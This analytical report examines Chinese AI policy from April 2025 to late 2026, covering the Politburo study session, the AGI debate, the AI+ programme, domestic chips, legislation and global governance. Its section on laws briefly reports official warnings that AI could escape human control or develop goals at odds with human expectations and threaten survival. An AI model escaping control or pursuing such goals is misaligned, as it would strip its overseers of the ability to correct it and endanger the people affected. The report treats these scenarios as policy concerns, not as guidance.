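Chinese-language commentary for Party readers said even less about the company. In May 2025 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran a long article by experts on large AI models, which opened with a quotation from Xi's speech. The article put China in the world's first tier, said that leading Chinese models had reached international standards in deep reasoning, and credited open models with breaking a Western monopoly. These descriptions fit DeepSeek well, but the article never named it. It did name the United States, which it described as seeking a monopoly over everything from chip design to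 model training. The writers wanted China to control its own basic models so that foreign suppliers could not cut it off.

In the summer of 2025, Li Shenglong, a professor at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, published *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics* in a Party magazine. He treats Xi's speech as the basis for future AI regulation. He mentions DeepSeek once, as the leading example of Chinese models that help officials run cities and public services.

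None of these publications says that DeepSeek prompted the session. This omission is only weak evidence against the idea, because Party writers would be reluctant to suggest that a start-up had set the Politburo's agenda. Still, the causal claim is an inference by foreign analysts, and no official statement supports it.

### The dispute over AGI

The claim that Xi was turning towards frontier AI led to debate about whether China was pursuing AGI. Loke thought Beijing expected to win its competition with the United States through adoption, without racing for an "elusive" general intelligence. Toner's list of subjects missing from the readout included AGI, which supported this view. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the strongest claim, arguing in *China's AI Strategy* (2025) that China was racing to embed AI throughout its economy rather than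 competing for AGI breakthroughs.

Rinehart quotes the readout at length, but only the paragraphs on industry, policy support and international cooperation. He omits the paragraph that fits his argument least well, in which Xi called for breakthroughs in basic theory and for domestic high-end chips. His other evidence is that most delegates to the national legislature's 2024 meeting considered AGI a distant goal. That meeting took place ten months before DeepSeek released R1, so it cannot show what Chinese officials thought afterwards.

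Johanna Costigan rejects the assumption that the Party would block AGI out of fear of losing control. She thinks policymakers are "tacitly supportive" of AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. This is plausible, but her main evidence is the popularity of the phrase "paradigm shift", which Xi used to mean a change in scientific research that need not involve AGI.

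In the spring, Jamestown had explained the session in terms of the trade war. In October 2025, it made a much stronger claim in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calling Xi's speech a "tacit endorsement of AGI" in the wake of R1 and the culmination of seven years of policy. Jamestown also argues that Beijing treats frontier research and wide adoption as two parts of one strategy. This is a useful correction to Rinehart and a fair description of the readout, in which Xi calls for both.

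Jamestown's inference from frontier research to AGI is weaker. It notes that the 2017 plan included general AI among the research aims of "new-generation" AI, and infers that Xi meant AGI when he spoke of new-generation technology. By that reasoning, almost every Chinese document on AI since 2017 endorses AGI. Jamestown also counts official support for "general large models" (通用大模型) as support for AGI, although the term means models that are not specialised for one industry. Its evidence from local governments is stronger. The city of Beijing helped to found an institute for general AI in 2020, and four days before the session Shanghai announced a programme covering several branches of AGI research.

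The *People's Daily* article supports Jamestown's view better than the readout does. It defines AGI as a system that can set and complete its own tasks in complex, changing surroundings, and calls for China to develop original technology for it. It also calls for research on "superalignment", or how people could keep control of AI more capable than themselves. These proposals were expert advice, not Politburo orders, but the writers evidently saw no conflict between them and Xi's speech.

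ChinaTalk concluded that Beijing's position on AGI remained ambiguous after the session. Xi did not particularly emphasize AGI, but his plans for computing power and data would also help a country that wanted to pursue it.

An earlier Politburo statement makes it harder to believe that DeepSeek changed the leaders' minds. According to *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the consultancy Sinolytics, China has never made AGI an official national goal, but the Politburo discussed it explicitly in April 2023. In the readout of that meeting, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean general-purpose AI. The meeting took place five months after ChatGPT's release, when Chinese companies were well behind. The term did not appear in the readout of the April 2025 session, held three months after R1's release.

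## What Beijing did next, April 2025 to December 2026

On 29 April 2025, four days after the study session, Xi visited a Shanghai incubator that houses more than 100 companies, many of them working on large AI models. Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025) linked the two events and reported Xi's remarks at both.

The visit is some evidence against Helen Toner's view that the newer kinds of AI did not especially interest the Politburo. Xi looked at an exhibition of large-model products and joined young developers who were discussing "the autonomous evolution of next-generation intelligent agents", which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. But according to Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai, stresses building globally influential sci-tech innovation hub* (2025), he asked in detail about the products' functions and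 market trends. That is close to the emphasis on application in his speech.

Xinhua mentioned DeepSeek once, to note that its home city of Hangzhou is less than 200 kilometres from Shanghai. The next day Xi chaired a meeting in Shanghai on the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the Party was then preparing. This suggests another reason for a session on AI in April 2025. The leaders had to decide what to put in the plan about AI, and would have had to do so even without DeepSeek.

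### Putting AI to use

In early June 2025, within six weeks of the study session, the industry ministry held a meeting to study Xi's latest instructions, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The ministry told officials to plan for both general-purpose and industry-specific models, support open-source communities and develop ways to detect AI-generated fakes.

The main measure was a guideline for the AI+ programme, which the State Council (2025) published on 26 August. It covered science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and set targets for the adoption rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are less demanding than they sound, partly because the guideline does not define adoption, so the percentages could refer to people, companies or devices. Smart terminals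 also include phones, computers, cars and household appliances with AI built in, so people replacing old phones would bring the country closer to the targets.

The State Council's guideline did not cite the study session, but it reused much of Xi's speech. It repeated his list of Chinese advantages in data, industry and applications, and his call for AI lessons at every stage of schooling. It also treated AI as an international public good. The session could have influenced the guideline's content and perhaps its timing, but the AI+ programme had begun a year before the session.

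The State Council's guideline has a section on open-source models, which the readout of Xi's April session did not mention. It called for better rewards for people who contribute to open-source AI and encouraged universities to count such work towards students' course credits. DeepSeek's success with an openly released model probably made open models a higher priority for officials who already favoured them. MERICS points out that the government had long supported open-source software as a way to depend less on foreign companies. In 2020 the industry ministry backed Gitee, a Chinese site where programmers share code, and a group of technology companies followed official policy by setting up a foundation for open-source projects.

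Xi's wording appeared in a more important document in October 2025, when the Party's Central Committee issued its recommendations for the new Five-Year Plan. The Committee called for AI+ to be carried out in full. It also repeated, almost word for word, Xi's demand that AI change how science is done and his list of laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines. This is the clearest textual sign that the session mattered, though the Committee may have taken both passages from drafts already in circulation.

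More detailed plans followed. The industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies completed one for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, in December 2025 and published it in January 2026. The agencies intend to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", in CSET's translation, as examples for other companies.

Local governments tried to outdo the national targets. In December 2025 Chongqing issued its own AI+ plan, which cites the State Council's guideline as its basis. The city aimed for 70% adoption by 2026, a year before the national deadline, and 80% by 2027. In July 2026 it adopted the national target of 90% by 2030 and added a goal of 250 billion yuan for its core AI industries, according to the Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). Provinces had competed similarly after the 2017 plan. This also fits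 Trivium's prediction of a wave of wasteful local support, although ambitious targets don't prove waste.

The Politburo returned to AI+ at its economic meeting of 30 July 2026. According to Xinhua's summary, it promised to carry the programme further, develop "new forms" of the intelligent economy, improve the governance of AI and give basic research stable, long-term support. These items were familiar from April 2025, but AI+ had since become ordinary economic policy, covered in a short passage on industry between plans for infrastructure and for upgrading old factories.

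### Domestic chips

In 2025, MERICS described three obstacles to producing the domestic high-end chips Xi had called for. Only one Chinese company, SMIC, could make chips with features as small as 7 nanometres, and Huawei had access to as much as 70% of its capacity, leaving little for other designers. China also could not yet produce the high-bandwidth memory that large AI models depend on. Finally, developers had written most AI models for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei had built an alternative, but its chips often crashed and developers were reluctant to move their models over.

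In its recommendations of October 2025, the Central Committee promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, foundational software and several other technologies, and placed this effort under the new-type national system. In July 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang repeated the call to mobilise resources nationwide for core technologies (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance*, 2026). Both statements resemble Xi's speech, but Beijing had announced the third round of its chip fund a year before the session, so the policy would probably have continued without the speech.

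Beijing's treatment of Nvidia went further than anything in the readout. In July 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip could be tracked or switched off from abroad. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors". In September, according to press reports, the regulator told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

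The new pressure reserved some demand for Huawei and its Chinese rivals, which fits Xi's goal of an "independent and controllable" system. But its immediate cause was a change in American policy that let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Without the pressure, Chinese companies would then have had little reason to put up with Huawei's software.

DeepSeek released its next major model, DeepSeek-V4, in April 2026, a year after the session. The China Daily editorial *Openness, cooperation serve AI development* (2026) praised DeepSeek's work with Huawei to make V4 run well on Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. It presented the work as part of China's push for self-reliance in response to Western export controls.

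The newspaper credited Ascend with running V4, not with training it. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks with few failures, and DeepSeek had earlier judged Huawei's best chip inadequate for this. V4 is good evidence that Chinese hardware and software had begun to work together as Xi wanted, at least for finished models, but not that DeepSeek could train models without Nvidia. China Daily conceded that some "bottleneck" problems remained in Chinese technology.

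Chinese chip companies did well commercially. In July 2026 the memory maker CXMT was valued at $85 billion in a record share offering in Shanghai, and China's chip exports nearly doubled in the first half of the year. Both figures come from headlines in South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026), and neither measures AI processor output. The newspaper attributed the rise in exports to the worldwide AI boom, and linked Beijing's faster pursuit of self-reliance to American restrictions on chips and on foreign access to top AI models.

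### Laws and the risk of losing control

At the study session, Xi had asked for faster work on AI laws. In October 2025 legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding its first article on AI. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It is a statement of policy with few legal consequences and places no specific duties on developers. Work on the amendment had begun by 2022, mainly to change the penalties, and AI was a late addition, so the session may have helped to get the article included.

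The rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025 but had been issued before the session. In November 2026, eighteen months after Xi's speech, the government's planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation. On legislation, Wagner and Zhou's doubts about the speech's effect proved more accurate than Singer's expectation of quick regulation.

The most concrete request in Xi's paragraph on risk was for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. The State Council copied the request into its AI+ guideline in August 2025, telling officials to "establish and improve" such systems, but it set no budget or deadline and put no agency in charge. In September, a revised safety framework prepared under the internet regulator covered the loss of human control over AI in more detail than the 2024 version. The framework is voluntary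 for companies and is not itself a working early-warning system.

A year later, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic were warning about. "Preparing" is probably the right word, since officials had written plans and standards, but none of the measures described here set up a national centre with the power to monitor frontier models and order a response.

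The language about the dangers of AI became stronger. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI must remain "always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). The Chinese text of the speech ends with a remark on preventing loss of control (失控).

In mid-November 2026, Qiushi went further, publishing an essay that warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The term usually means that AI improves itself faster and faster, although some Chinese readers read it more loosely as a burst of intelligence. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

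The essay shows that the Party now allows its main theory journal to discuss human extinction as a possible result of AI, but not that the Politburo had the same fear in April 2025. AI became much more capable in the nineteen months between the two texts. As jacquesthibs also notes, the essay did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

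### Cooperation abroad

Beijing soon acted on the last paragraph of Xi's speech. On 26 July 2025, three months after the session, Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at that year's Shanghai conference, and the government published an action plan for global AI governance. A year later Xi announced that the organisation had been established in Shanghai.

This work had started before the session. Xi launched his Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2024 China sponsored a United Nations resolution on helping countries develop AI. American policy was another motive. Three days before Li spoke, the Trump administration had published its own AI plan, which included exporting American AI to allies.

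Xi's July 2026 speech was his fullest public statement on AI since the session, and the two are easy to compare.

| Subject | April 2025 readout | July 2026 speech |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response | The same systems, with AI "always under human control" |
| Public goods | AI can be an international public good | China provides international public goods in AI |
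| Global rules | A global framework at an early date | The same, with an important role for the United Nations |
| Developing countries | Help with building technical abilities | 5,000 training places in five years, and cooperation centres with six groups of countries |
| Technology | Self-reliance, domestic chips and software | Open source, cooperation and sharing |

The change in the second row supports ChinaTalk's view that Xi did not mean safety when he called AI a public good. In 2026 he offered training, technical cooperation and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

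The change in the last row mostly reflects the audience. Xi had called for self-reliance when speaking to Chinese scientists in Beijing the same month, but that call would have been odd at a conference about international cooperation. In Shanghai he instead objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American export controls.

Cooperation with the United States came late and remained vague. On 20 November 2026, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary added that they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese record of the meeting gives little further detail.

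### Signs of a turn to frontier AI

Central policy documents since April 2025 contain some support for frontier research, but little sign that Beijing has concentrated money and scarce chips on a few leading developers or made AGI a stated national aim. It would probably have done both if the session had marked a turn to frontier AI.

In the AI+ guideline, the State Council backed new model designs, more efficient training and very large computing clusters, all of which would help a company trying to build the most capable models. But it set no targets for what those models should be able to do, and the guideline's percentage targets are for adoption. The guideline never mentioned AGI, and neither did Xi in July 2026, even though he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines".

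Jamestown interprets the guideline differently, arguing that by setting targets for intelligent agents, the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". This stretches the term "AGI" too far, because a new phone would count towards the target, as would an agent that books deliveries or handles invoices.

The state also spent mainly on things every model developer needs, such as chips, and left the developers to compete. MERICS found in 2025 that direct help for model developers consisted largely of local vouchers covering 20% to 50% of the cost of computing power. Shenzhen, the most generous city, capped its vouchers at a total of 500 million yuan a year. The third round of the national chip fund is 680 times that amount, although it will be spent over many years.

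Chinese companies have been more open about their ambitions. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and named superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, as the final goal. By November 2026 the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Zhipu's aim fits that impression better than Wu's does.

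The Politburo's later study topics also point to a broader strategy. On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a session on "future industries", where Xi stressed comparative advantages and steady progress, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). State media came to treat leading AI models as one national success among several. In August 2026 Global Times' *Decoding the Book of Xi Jinping* (2026) listed DeepSeek and Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, alongside a Chinese airliner and Unitree's robots.

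Beijing could still be giving particular developers more help than it admits. The supervision of DeepSeek's staff and investors in 2025 became known only through press reports. The government would also have good reason to keep quiet about any special access to chips, since publicity could invite new American restrictions.
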